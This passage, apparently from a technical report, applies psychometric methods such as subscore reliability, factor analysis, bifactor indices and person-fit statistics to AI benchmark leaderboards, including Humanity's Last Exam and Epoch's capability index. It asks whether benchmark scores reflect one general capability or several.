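| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 6.0 points | 0.92 | 0.41 |
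| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 1.6 points | 0.99 | 0.91 |

Haberman, Sinharay and colleagues advise in *Subscores* that lengthening a typical professional test from 30 questions to 60 or 90 is rarely worth the trouble. That advice does not apply to closely matched AI models. With a true standard deviation of 5 points, a benchmark of this kind would need about 230 tasks to reach a reliability of 0.70.

These figures understate how reliable a ranking is when the models are all tested on the same tasks. If a benchmark happens to contain unusually hard tasks, every model loses points, so the order changes less than the individual scores do.

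Suppose two models each solve 33 of the 66 tasks. If their successes were independent, they would get different results on about 33 tasks, and the standard error of the difference between their scores would be 8.7 points. But models tend to fail on the same hard tasks. If they get different results on only 16, the standard error is 6.1 points. This cuts the error variance by about half, which raises the reliability for ranking frontier models from 0.40 to about 0.58.

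The error cancels only as far as the models share tasks, so rankings on the AA Index benefit more than rankings on the ECI.

Haberman's test concerns differences between test-takers who answer the same questions, so 0.58 is the right reliability to use here. Suppose the total has a reliability of 0.85 among frontier models. The Terminal-Bench score would then add value only if its true correlation with the total were below √(0.58 / 0.85), or 0.83. Across a wide range of models, with reliabilities of 0.96 for the subscore and 0.99 for the total, the limit would be 0.98, and almost any subscore would pass. A subscore can therefore be informative on a full leaderboard but not for choosing between the top five models. The reverse is also possible, because true correlations tend to fall among models of similar ability. Each population therefore needs its own calculation.

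### Subject scores on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions, each labeled with one of eight subjects. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) tests whether those labels correspond to separate abilities.

They gave the 513 text-only multiple-choice questions to 37 models, including small open-weight models such as Mistral-7B and stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.7. They kept the 29 models with valid answers to at least 95% of the questions, and dropped 85 questions that every model got wrong. They then fitted the S-shaped curve that Epoch uses for the ECI to the remaining 428 questions, with a difficulty and a slope for each question instead of each benchmark.

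Sharma and colleagues had too few models for a confirmatory factor analysis, the usual next step, so they calculated four statistics and compared each with its value in simulated data. They simulated hundreds of sets of results for 29 models that had only one ability, to see how much apparent subject structure would arise by chance. They also simulated models with separate but correlated abilities, to see how often each statistic would detect them.

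| Statistic | Actual result | Average with only one ability | Chance of detecting abilities that correlate at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in the main answer patterns that subject labels explain | 3.5% | 3.1% | 79% |
| Extra correlation between questions in the same subject, after removing general ability (in standard deviations) | 0.016 | 0.006 | 55% to 72% |
| Lowest correlation between ability in one subject and overall ability | 0.81 | 0.82 | 17% to 21% |
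| Median rank correlation between models' scores in two subjects | 0.43 | 0.68 | 26% to 31% |

The first three results are close to what a single ability would produce. With 29 models and short subject tests, chance alone produces correlations as low as 0.81, so that figure is not good evidence of a separate skill. The first statistic is the strongest evidence against separate subject abilities, because it would probably have detected them if they correlated at 0.8 or less. If they correlated at 0.9, it would have missed them about two times in three.

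The fourth result, unlike the others, is evidence against a single ability. Only 0.6% of the one-ability simulations produced a median correlation as low as 0.43. After correcting for the four tests, a result this extreme would occur by chance at most 2.4% of the time. Models' rankings change from subject to subject more than a single ability would predict, although questions in the same subject do not cluster together. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the labels do not support claims about distinct capabilities, but that small differences between subjects remain possible.

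Some of the subject scores would be too imprecise to use even if the subjects were distinct. Engineering has 18 questions in the analysis, and the models' average accuracy on them was 13%. A score at that level has a standard error of about 8 points, so scores of 10% and 20% are hard to tell apart.

The total has the opposite strengths. Its reliability across all 29 models, estimated by comparing two halves of the questions, was 0.96. But the questions are most informative about models of middling ability, and the total is much less precise for the two or three strongest models. As with the 66-task benchmark, high reliability across a wide range of models does not guarantee a trustworthy ranking of the top few.

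These findings cover about a fifth of the exam, and a model can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question by eliminating wrong options. The study looked only at subject labels, so it could have missed skills that cut across subjects. It also did not test the division between reasoning and knowledge questions in HLE-Diamond, the version in the AA Index.

Grouping a test's questions differently can make its subscores more informative. *IRT scoring procedures for TIMSS data* examines countries' results on an international school mathematics test. Scores in the test's official content areas correlate above 0.95, so they are nearly interchangeable. Subscores based on how countries' answers varied have low to moderate correlations, so they carry more distinct information.

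### How benchmarks report their parts

According to Sharma and colleagues, most benchmark studies report subject scores as well as an overall score without testing whether the subjects are distinct. A separate question is whether several benchmarks together reflect one capability, and answering it requires a factor analysis across benchmarks.

*The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) introduces HARMONY, a measure of how evenly a model performs across a benchmark's subdomains. The paper applies it to 19 benchmarks and five families of models, and finds that overall scores are more likely to overstate broad competence on benchmarks with low HARMONY. It recommends publishing HARMONY alongside accuracy.

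Uneven accuracy is a good reason not to describe a model as equally competent in everything, but it does not show that the subscores have added value. If every model scores 30 points lower in organic chemistry than in biology, a model's total may still predict its organic chemistry score very well. The subscore would then fail Haberman's test because it does not help to distinguish one model from another.

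Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that most target an ability with several components. They advise developers to measure each component separately, which seems to conflict with the evidence from Humanity's Last Exam. For GSM8K, whose creators attribute its difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, they suggest labelling each problem with how much of each skill it requires.

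The advice is sound if developers write enough questions for each component and check that the results differ. Giving components separate labels doesn't ensure that they measure different things. For example, Sinharay and colleagues describe a test of computer and information skills for which an expert committee identified seven areas of performance. The test-takers' answers reflected only one factor, and the publisher reports a single score.

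## Whether benchmark scores reflect one capability or several

Within Humanity's Last Exam, subject scores look much as they would if models had a single ability. The ECI relies on the broader assumption that one capability can account for results on abstract puzzles, software engineering and research mathematics. Researchers test this assumption with factor analysis, as psychologists do with IQ tests. Most studies find one dominant factor, but much of it reflects newer and larger models doing better at almost everything, so it is little help to someone choosing between two models released in the same month.

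### How factor analysis counts abilities

Factor analysis is a way to find a few unobserved variables, called factors, that could have produced the correlations between every pair of benchmarks. A benchmark's loading on a factor is how strongly its scores depend on that factor. If there is only one factor, the correlation between two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings. For example, if mathematics has a loading of 0.8 and science 0.7, their scores should correlate at 0.56. If they correlate at 0.80 instead, they share something that the single factor leaves out, and a model with a second factor would fit the data better.

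Many studies use a simpler method, principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much variance as possible, then a second sum that is uncorrelated with the first and captures as much of the remaining variance as possible, and so on. Unlike a factor, which includes only variance that benchmarks share, a component can also include variance specific to single benchmarks. A component that explains 75% of the total variance is therefore a different finding from a factor that explains 75% of the common variance.

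With either method, researchers have to decide how many dimensions are real. The size of a component is its eigenvalue, which gives its variance in units of one benchmark. For twelve benchmarks, the eigenvalues add up to 12. If every pair correlates at *r*, then:

largest eigenvalue = 1 + 11*r*

If twelve benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.79, the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix is 9.7 and the other eleven are 0.21 each. If the benchmarks were uncorrelated, all twelve eigenvalues would be 1 in an unlimited sample of models, but in a small sample chance makes some of them larger. Parallel analysis estimates how much larger by generating many sets of random scores for the same number of models and benchmarks. The researcher keeps a component only if its eigenvalue exceeds 95% of the random ones in the same position.

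### When a test measures one thing well enough

Tests rarely have exactly one factor, so psychometricians have rules for when a general factor is strong enough to treat the total score as a measure of one thing. They usually start with a bifactor model, in which a general factor affects every item, each group factor affects only the items in its group, and error accounts for the remaining variation in scores. For an AI index, the items would be benchmarks and the groups would be fields such as coding.

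Suppose an index has three coding and three mathematics benchmarks. Each has a loading of 0.8 on the general factor and 0.4 on the factor for its field. The general factor then accounts for 64% of the variance in each benchmark (0.8²) and the field for 16% (0.4²), which leaves 20% for error. Three statistics summarise this structure:

- **Explained common variance (ECV)** is the general factor's share of the variance that all the factors explain. Here it is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.16), or 0.80.
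- **Omega hierarchical (ωH)** is the general factor's share of the variance in the total score. In a sum of the six scores, the general factor contributes (6 × 0.8)², or 23.04, the two fields contribute 2 × (3 × 0.4)², or 2.88, and error contributes 6 × 0.2, or 1.2. The result is 23.04 / 27.12, or 0.85.
- **The percentage of uncontaminated correlations (PUC)** is the share of pairs whose two members belong to different groups, so that only the general factor connects them. Here it is 9 of 15 pairs, or 0.60.

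*A Measurement Invariance Analysis of the Anxiety Scale for Autism–Adults* lists three published cut-offs, and *Dublin Anti-Bullying Self-Efficacy Scales* adds the last one below.

| Condition for treating a test as measuring one thing | Six-benchmark example |
|---|---|
| ECV of at least 0.85 (Stucky and Edelen) | Fails |
| ECV above 0.70 and PUC above 0.70 (Rodriguez and colleagues) | Fails |
| If PUC is below 0.80: ECV above 0.60 and ωH above 0.70 (Reise and colleagues) | Passes |
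| If PUC is below 0.70: ECV above 0.70 and ωH above 0.80 | Passes |

Researchers have not agreed on a single cut-off, so the choice of cut-off can determine whether scores are judged to reflect one capability or several. For example, *Psychometric comparison of five short forms of the DASS* requires an ECV of about 0.70 and an ωH of about 0.80, and treats intermediate values as evidence of a strong general factor alongside real differences between areas.

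A test's total score can be very consistent and still fail most of these rules. *Motor action observation evaluation questionnaire* reports a reliability of 0.915 for the total, but an ωH of only 0.548 and an ECV of 0.441. Nearly half of the variance in that total comes from something other than the general factor. By contrast, the questionnaire on clinical placements in *Evaluating real-patient learning in medical education* has an ωH of 0.87 and an ECV of 0.82, which is just short of the strictest cut-off.

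A publisher can also raise ωH by adding more fields. If the example had twelve benchmarks in four fields, with the same loadings, ωH would rise from 0.85 to 0.92, because strengths and weaknesses in separate fields partly cancel when the total covers more fields. ECV would still be 0.80. The total would be a purer measure of the general factor, but each model's profile would be just as uneven.

### Evidence for one dominant factor

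Epoch AI measures how similarly benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation across pairs of benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so agreement across categories is almost as strong as agreement within them. Epoch gives this as a reason for building the ECI. However, some pairs of benchmarks may have as few as five models in common, and a correlation of 0.73 among five models is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.98.

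The ECI's correlation with individual benchmarks ranges from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. Some correlation is expected because each of those benchmarks contributes to the ECI.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a component analysis of the data behind the index, in which the first component explains about half of the variance. Its main weights are all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, so a model's score on this component is close to its average across benchmarks.

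The next component was borderline significant in a parallel analysis. It gives positive weights to agentic benchmarks, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative weights to vision and advanced mathematics benchmarks. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models. The five that scored lowest were all OpenAI models, so the component could equally reflect a difference between the two developers' priorities.

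Many scores were missing from the data for this analysis, so Epoch estimated each one from the five most similar models. These estimates may make the models' profiles look more alike than they are.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a stronger general factor. In an analysis of 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, parallel analysis kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance.

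### How release dates inflate correlations

These studies include models of very different ages, and an old model usually does worse than a new one on any benchmark. Two benchmarks can therefore correlate strongly even if they test unrelated skills.

Suppose scores on a coding test and a physics test both rise by 30 points a year. Models released on the same day vary around this trend with a standard deviation of 8 points on each test, and a model that scores above the trend on one test is no more likely to do so on the other. If models appear at a steady rate, the correlation between the two tests depends only on the length of the period the sample covers.

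| Period covered by the sample | Correlation between the two tests |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.07 |
| 6 months | 0.23 |
| 1 year | 0.54 |
| 2 years | 0.82 |

Epoch AI warns that how closely benchmarks agree depends partly on the range of models they cover. One benchmark it uses, METR's measure of how long a task models can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart rank in roughly the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

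Researchers can reduce the effect of release date by subtracting the score expected for each model's date and analysing what remains. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) did this for 19 models with results on five older benchmarks. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in each benchmark. Removing it lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. Parallel analysis still retained only that component, so release date explained only part of the general factor.

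Krakauer also argues that the general factor is breaking up. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among later ones. But the last group has only four models, and with so few, even unrelated scores on four benchmarks would give the first component about 60% of the variance on average. The fall to 64% could therefore be due to chance.

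Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides specialization, because the remaining parts of the five benchmark scores correlated at −0.24 on average after the first component was removed. However, subtracting a component that weights five benchmarks almost equally forces each model's remaining scores to add up to about zero, which alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The positive correlations that remained between MATH and GPQA Diamond (0.59) and between GSM8K and the coding benchmark HumanEval (0.53) are more informative, and may indicate separate skills in difficult reasoning and in carrying out routine steps.

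### Zhu's structural and predictive tests

Zhu did the most thorough study of a recent leaderboard, using Artificial Analysis data from 6 July 2026. Of the 421 configurations with enough results to include, 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks, and the study's main conclusions are based on those 96.

Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid work: GDPval, Terminal-Bench 2.1, and two tests of tool use, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking. Zhu calls these economic benchmarks and wanted to know whether they measure a different capability from the one the academic tests measure. Zhu fixed four hypotheses before analysing the data.

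Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. Parallel analysis kept only one factor, because the largest eigenvalue was 9.53, far above its threshold of 1.79, and the next was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. By the rule Zhu had set, the economic benchmarks therefore did not form a factor of their own.

This result is weak evidence that the economic benchmarks measure nothing distinct, because parallel analysis could hardly have produced any other result. Suppose the four economic benchmarks correlated perfectly with one another, and every other pair correlated at 0.75. The economic benchmarks would clearly share something extra, yet the second eigenvalue would be only 0.74. Even if the other correlations were 0.50, it would be 1.41, still below the threshold. When a general factor is this strong, parallel analysis can miss a large group factor.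 The same limitation applies to the single factor that Haznitrama and colleagues found.

Zhu also extracted three factors to see how the benchmarks would group. After adjustment for release date, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on one factor. AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge, did too, so "paid work" does not exactly describe what that factor measures. GPQA Diamond and the instruction-following test IFBench defined a second, academic factor, and CritPt's physics problems defined a third. The economic factor correlated at 0.67 with the physics factor, and the academic factor correlated with it at 0.72, so the three are far from independent.

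**The effect of release date.** In the three-factor solution, the first factor explained 74.5% of the common variance. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in models' scores on that factor (R² = 0.505). When Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark and repeated the analysis, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%. These shares are only rough equivalents of ECV because they do not come from a bifactor model, but the 0.70 cut-off would classify the benchmarks as one-dimensional before the adjustment and multidimensional after it.

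The fall was 14.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to 32.7, so the data are compatible with no fall. Zhu had predicted a fall of at least 15 points and reports that the prediction was not met. When the analysis used one entry per model instead of one per effort setting, the fall was 24.1 points, which would have met the prediction.

Removing the date trend also removes real progress. If newer models are better because their developers improved reasoning in general, the adjustment subtracts that improvement along with everything else that changed over time. The adjusted figures are useful for comparing models of the same age, but they are not a more accurate estimate of what the benchmarks measure.

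Zhu then hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted each model's score on it from the other eleven. One prediction used the average of the eleven scores, and another used three factors estimated from them. To keep the test fair, Zhu estimated the factors and the prediction equation on four-fifths of the models, predicted scores for the remaining fifth, and rotated until every model had a prediction.

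Three factors explained 81% of the variance in the hidden scores, compared with 77% for the average alone. In standardised units, using three factors lowered the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). On a benchmark where models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical error would fall from 9.5 points to 8.7. The improvement was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks, but the interval for the fourth, τ²-Bench, included zero.

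These results come from ridge regression, a linear method that limits the size of its coefficients. The advantage depended on the method.

| Prediction method | Reduction in mean squared error from using three factors |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression (linear) | 0.037 |
| Elastic net (linear) | 0.036 |
| Random forest (decision trees) | −0.23 |
| Gradient boosting (decision trees) | −0.18 |

Using three factors made the decision trees' predictions much worse. Tree methods divide the models into groups at cut-off values, and 96 models is a small sample for learning cut-offs on several variables at once. The trees also predicted less accurately than ridge regression when given only the average. The linear results are therefore more credible, but the finding reverses with the choice of method, so it is less certain than its narrow interval suggests.

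Using three factors also improved the linear predictions for seven of the eight non-economic benchmarks, by a slightly larger average of 0.048. Zhu concludes that one index misses some of the structure in the twelve benchmarks, and that the economic benchmarks share this structure without forming a separate factor.

Zhu predicted each economic benchmark from the other three as well as the academic tests. Some of the benefit may therefore come from closely related benchmarks, such as the two versions of Terminal-Bench in the data. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four economic benchmarks together would have been a stricter test.

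### Model size and other factor counts

On older leaderboards of open-weight models, model size has an effect similar to that of release date. Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 groups of reasoning puzzles from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. Removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48 and the largest eigenvalue from 11.70 to 9.34. Parallel analysis kept five factors before the adjustment and six after. With so many models, random data produce eigenvalues only slightly above 1, so parallel analysis can keep smaller factors than it could with Zhu's sample of 96.

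In Kearns's ordinary factor model, a dominant factor explained 72% of the common variance, and larger AI models scored higher on it. In Kearns's preferred model, which includes size as a cause of the capabilities, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was mostly a proxy for size.

But including size did not produce that split. The preferred model also uses a logit transformation, which stretches differences between scores near 0% and 100%. When Kearns used the transformation without including size, the split was almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. Both versions allow the factors to correlate, so a general ability could still underlie all three. The fall in correlations is better evidence that size matters.

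Zhu originally read Kearns's figures as a fall from 72% to 41% caused by adjusting for size, and based the 15-point prediction on that reading. Zhu later acknowledged the mistake but kept the threshold.

Other studies from 2026 disagree about the number of dimensions:

- Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed individual answers from more than 4,000 open-weight models and preferred a bifactor model, with a general factor and one for each of six benchmarks.
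- Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, found that a general factor plus three others predicted 65 models' results on unseen tasks better than a single ability did.
- According to Zhu, Maimon and colleagues found eight factors in 60 models' results on 44 benchmarks, using a more lenient rule than parallel analysis.

Every study that estimates a general factor finds a strong one. The number of smaller factors depends on the benchmarks, the sample size and the rule for deciding which factors to keep, so the studies' different counts contradict each other less than they seem to.

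Small factors can still affect the top of a ranking. Hardy and colleagues compared the leaderboard's ranking with one based on the general factor alone. The two rankings correlated at 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% kept its place in that group. Their estimate of the general factor also adjusts for model size, type of training and who submitted the model, so the benchmark factors don't explain all of the change.

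### An ECI with four abilities

In September 2026, researchers refitted the ECI with four abilities per model instead of one. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, and a model's expected score depends on the weighted sum of its abilities. The researchers also included nine groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts.

They named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most:

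| Ability | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract and visual puzzles, such as ARC-AGI and VPCT |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, and the chemistry and biology parts of WMDP |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, such as SWE-Bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests, such as BoolQ and OpenBookQA |

A single scale that ranks benchmarks by difficulty cannot fit both people and models. Most people get nearly everything right on ARC-AGI and do little better than chance on GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern, so either ranking of the two benchmarks would be wrong for one group.

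The four-ability version predicted left-out scores far better than a single scale did, by about 1,000 points, give or take 33, on the researchers' measure of predictive accuracy. However, the comparison included the human groups and the puzzles that people find easy, so some of the gain comes from describing how people differ from models. It is not clear how much four abilities would help with models alone.

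The data were barely sufficient for the task. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the same analysis arrived at two different sets of abilities. The researchers therefore added two assumptions:

- Experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and a committee is at least as good as its members.
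- Each new release in a model family is probably better than the one before, unless the data indicate otherwise.

The runs still disagreed when the human ordering was the only assumption. With both assumptions, all ten runs found the same four abilities, but they still disagreed when fitted with three abilities instead of four. Even in the final version, four of the ten runs reached a different solution for agentic capabilities, which fit the scores equally well but placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently. The positions of frontier models did not change.

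Nobody had run the legacy ability's most characteristic benchmarks on a model released after mid-2024, so a frontier model's position on that ability comes almost entirely from the assumptions. The refit therefore has at most three abilities that are useful for comparing frontier models.

This refit makes it harder to defend a single scale as a full description of both people and AI. Its four abilities are provisional, though, because different benchmarks or more complete data could produce a different set.

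### Why benchmark scores rise together

A general factor is a pattern in the correlations between benchmark scores, and it can arise without a general ability. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many kinds of task, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers pay to improve them all at once because customers want models that can do everything.

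Benchmark scores would look much the same whether they reflected one capability or several separate ones that developers happened to improve together. The table of correlations by sampling period is an example of the second case, since its two skills are connected only because developers improve both.

Psychologists have had a similar argument about people for over a century. In 1904, Charles Spearman attributed the correlations among mental tests to a single general intelligence. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the same correlations could arise if each test drew on many small abilities and the tests had some of those abilities in common. Krakauer points out that a general factor for AI models could likewise come from a shared mechanism, overlapping training data, or later models being better.

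Epoch considers the Claude component slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also favours this explanation, although such data might improve other skills too.

AI systems have differed in whether skill at one task came with skill at others. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else, whereas early language models, trained only to predict text, outperformed specialised systems on many language tasks.

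A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for. If benchmark scores reflect one underlying capability, scores on that benchmark should still follow the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues came close to such a test with Raven's matrices, visual puzzles from human intelligence testing. Scores on the image version had a correlation of only 0.09 with models' average on standard benchmarks. But they tested only ten models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The puzzles are also well known, so models may have trained on them, and the result may reflect difficulty with images more than difficulty with reasoning. When the researchers averaged the Raven's results with those from tests of working memory and mental flexibility, the correlation with standard benchmarks was 0.86.

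A buyer can treat a high total as good evidence about a task that no benchmark covers if the general factor is deep. If the factor is contingent, the total is good evidence only about the kinds of task that developers have chosen to improve.

### Comparing models of the same age

Across a wide range of models, a strong general factor means that the ranking depends fairly little on which benchmarks are used. If every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.79, two indices of six benchmarks each would correlate at 0.96, even with no benchmark in common. The publisher of a formative composite such as the AA Index doesn't need a general factor to justify its total. A general factor still helps, because readers who would have chosen other weights would get much the same order.

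Among models of similar age, the choice matters more. In the example of two unrelated skills, the correlation in a six-month sample was 0.23. At that level, the same two indices would correlate at only 0.64. Real correlations within six months are probably higher, because that period includes both large and small models. They are likely to be lower among the frontier models that most headlines compare.

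The total also predicts individual benchmark scores less well when models are closer in general capability. In Zhu's data, the average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variance in a hidden benchmark. Release date accounts for about half of the general factor, so among models released at the same time the figure would fall to about 62%, if nothing else changed. Among a few leading models whose general capability varied only a fifth as much as in the full sample, it would be about 12%.

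The choice between two models depends on how large a lead the total predicts. The table uses Zhu's prediction errors to estimate how often the model with the higher predicted score would do better on a new benchmark. The estimates assume that the errors are independent and normally distributed, and that scores on the new benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points.

| Predicted lead | Chance of actually doing better, from the average score | Chance of actually doing better, from three factors |
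|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 62% | 63% |
| 10 points | 77% | 79% |
| 20 points | 93% | 95% |
| 40 points | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A buyer can safely rely on the total score when one model is a generation ahead. When the predicted lead is 4 points, choosing by the total is not much better than guessing, and using three factors instead of one index hardly helps. Testing the models directly on the buyer's own kind of work would be far more useful.

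Even when scores across many models show a strong general factor, the overall score can describe an individual model poorly, just as an IQ score can describe a person poorly. Finding the models with very uneven profiles requires checking each model's own results.

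## Checking whether one model fits the scale used to score it

A scale can work well for most test-takers but fail for one. Psychometricians look for these cases by measuring person fit, which is how well one test-taker's pattern of results agrees with the statistical model used to score everyone. Unlike scatter, person fit takes difficulty into account, so a high score on an easy test and a low score on a hard one doesn't necessarily count as misfit.

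### The lz statistic

The best-known measure of person fit is lz, the standardised log-likelihood, which Drasgow, Levine and Williams (1985) introduced in *Appropriateness Measurement with Polychotomous Item Response Models and Standardized Indices*. The tester first estimates a person's ability, then works out the chance that someone with that ability would answer each question correctly. From these chances:

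*l* = sum over all questions of ln(chance of the result the person actually got)

lz = (*l* − expected value of *l*) / standard deviation of *l*

A value near 0 means the pattern is about as likely as most patterns at that ability, and a large negative value means it is improbable.

Suppose Anna and Ben each get two of four questions right. The questions have equal slopes, so both people receive the same ability estimate.

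| Chance of a correct answer | 90% | 70% | 30% | 10% | lz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | +0.9 |
| Ben | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | −4.8 |

Ben has the same total as Anna, but his *l* is ln 0.1 + ln 0.3 + ln 0.3 + ln 0.1, or −7.01. The scale predicts an average of −1.87 for people of his ability, with a standard deviation of 1.08, so his result is almost five standard deviations below average.

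Testers often compare lz with a normal curve, on which 5% of values fall below −1.64. But they have to estimate ability from the same answers, which makes every pattern look more probable than it should. As a result, lz flags too few people, even on long tests. Tom Snijders published a corrected version, called lz*, in 2001.

On short tests, lz* has the opposite fault and flags too many people who fit the scale. In Sinharay's simulations (*Simplicity Above Elegance*, 2026), a cut-off meant to flag 1% of these people flagged 1.7% on a 12-question test and 1.3% on a 72-question test. A modified version of lz* reduced these figures to 1.2% and 1.1%.

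The statistic also detects some problems better than others. Drasgow and Levine (1986), in *Optimal detection of certain forms of inappropriate test scores*, found it "far from optimal" for detecting people whose scores were too low because of reading problems or a bad test-taking strategy.

### What testing programmes do with a flagged score

*Person Fit Statistics*, a note on the research, repeats four options that Smith set out in 1985 for when a person's answers don't fit the scale. The tester can report several ability estimates, each from a part of the test that does fit, or remove some answers, such as unreached questions at the end, and estimate the ability again. The tester can also withhold the score and retest the person, or decide that the error is too small to matter.

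The right choice depends on the cause, which lz does not identify. Ben may have copied answers to the hard questions or been careless with the easy ones. Sinharay advises people investigating cheating to combine person fit with other evidence, such as seating charts, video and interviews.

Misfit often has little effect on prediction or ranking. Schmitt, Cortina and Whitney (1993), in *Appropriateness fit and criterion-related validity*, found that the lz index for a single test made little difference to how well test scores predicted outcomes, although a version that combined several tests was more promising. *How serious is IRT misfit for practical decision making* (2015) found in simulations that removing questions that did not fit the scale usually changed test-takers' rank order very little.

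### A version for the ECI

The ECI formula gives an expected score for every model on every benchmark, along with a standard deviation around it, so anyone with the fitted values can calculate a model's misfit:

misfit = (actual score − expected score μ) / (2σ√(μ(1 − μ)))

Suppose a model has scored 70% on WeirdML and 26% on ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. Their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Rearranging the formula gives the capability that each score implies by itself:

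capability = difficulty + ln(score / (1 − score)) / slope

For WeirdML this is 145.4 + 0.847 / 0.08, or about 156. For ARC-AGI it is 145.4 − 1.046 / 0.21, or about 140. The 16-point gap is more than a year of progress at the recent pace of frontier models.

If both benchmarks have a noise level of 0.1, a capability of about 142.6 best fits both scores. This is much closer to 140 than to 156 because a benchmark's influence grows roughly with the square of its slope, which gives ARC-AGI six to seven times the weight of WeirdML. A noise level of 0.1 is realistic because predictions in Ho and colleagues' data typically missed by about 10 percentage points.

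| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 70% | 26% |
| Expected score at a capability of 142.6 | 44% | 36% |
| Standard deviation around the expected score | 9.9 points | 9.6 points |
| Misfit | +2.6 | −1.0 |

An equivalent of lz combines these misfits. If they follow a normal curve, it simplifies to:

lz ≈ (number of benchmarks − sum of squared misfits) / √(2 × number of benchmarks)

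The squared misfits add up to 7.6, so lz is (2 − 7.6) / 2, or −2.8. The normal curve approximates lz poorly with only two benchmarks, and the capability estimate again comes from the same scores. A chi-squared test with one degree of freedom accounts for both problems, and gives a 0.6% chance of a conflict at least this large if the formula is right.

A real ECI uses at least four results, but four are too few to detect most specialists. Suppose a model scores one standard deviation above expectations on half its benchmarks and one below on the other half. If the benchmarks are equally informative and the false-alarm rate is 5%, the chi-squared test would flag the model about 35% of the time with four benchmarks, 56% with ten and 79% with twenty.

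Some misfits will also be due to chance. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, and if every model fitted the scale perfectly, about a dozen would still have misfits above 2.6 or below −2.6. The number could be higher, because their prediction errors passed one test of normality but failed three.

### What the ECI's interval leaves out

In the example, the conflict among the model's results has almost no effect on the width of its credible interval. The table compares this model with another whose scores match the formula's predictions.

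| | Scores agree (44% and 36%) | Scores conflict (70% and 26%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting capability | 142.7 | 142.6 |
| 90% interval | ±3.0 | ±2.9 |
| Sum of squared misfits | 0 | 7.6 |

This is because the interval depends on the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed scores at each possible capability. The best estimate is where the likelihood peaks, and the interval is wide if the likelihood falls slowly on either side. How quickly it falls depends mainly on the benchmarks' slopes and noise levels. Conflicting scores lower the whole curve, because no capability explains both of them well, but barely change its width. Before calculating the interval, the method rescales the curve so that the probabilities add up to 1, which removes the difference in height.

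The same thing happens with two thermometers that each have a known error of 0.5°C. The average of their readings has a calculated error of about 0.35°C whether they show 38.4°C and 38.6°C or 37°C and 40°C. This error depends only on the thermometers' stated accuracy, so it stays the same even when the readings differ enough to suggest that one thermometer is broken.

Epoch AI estimates noise from the data, but only as one level per benchmark, shared by all models. A model that fits badly therefore makes its benchmarks look slightly noisier for every model. If 50 models have taken a benchmark with a noise level of 0.100, one misfit of 2.6 would raise that level to about 0.105. The effect is larger on a benchmark with few results. Even then, the formula has no term to widen the interval only for the model whose results conflict.

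In the example, the interval runs from about 139.7 to 145.5 and excludes the 156 that WeirdML implies.

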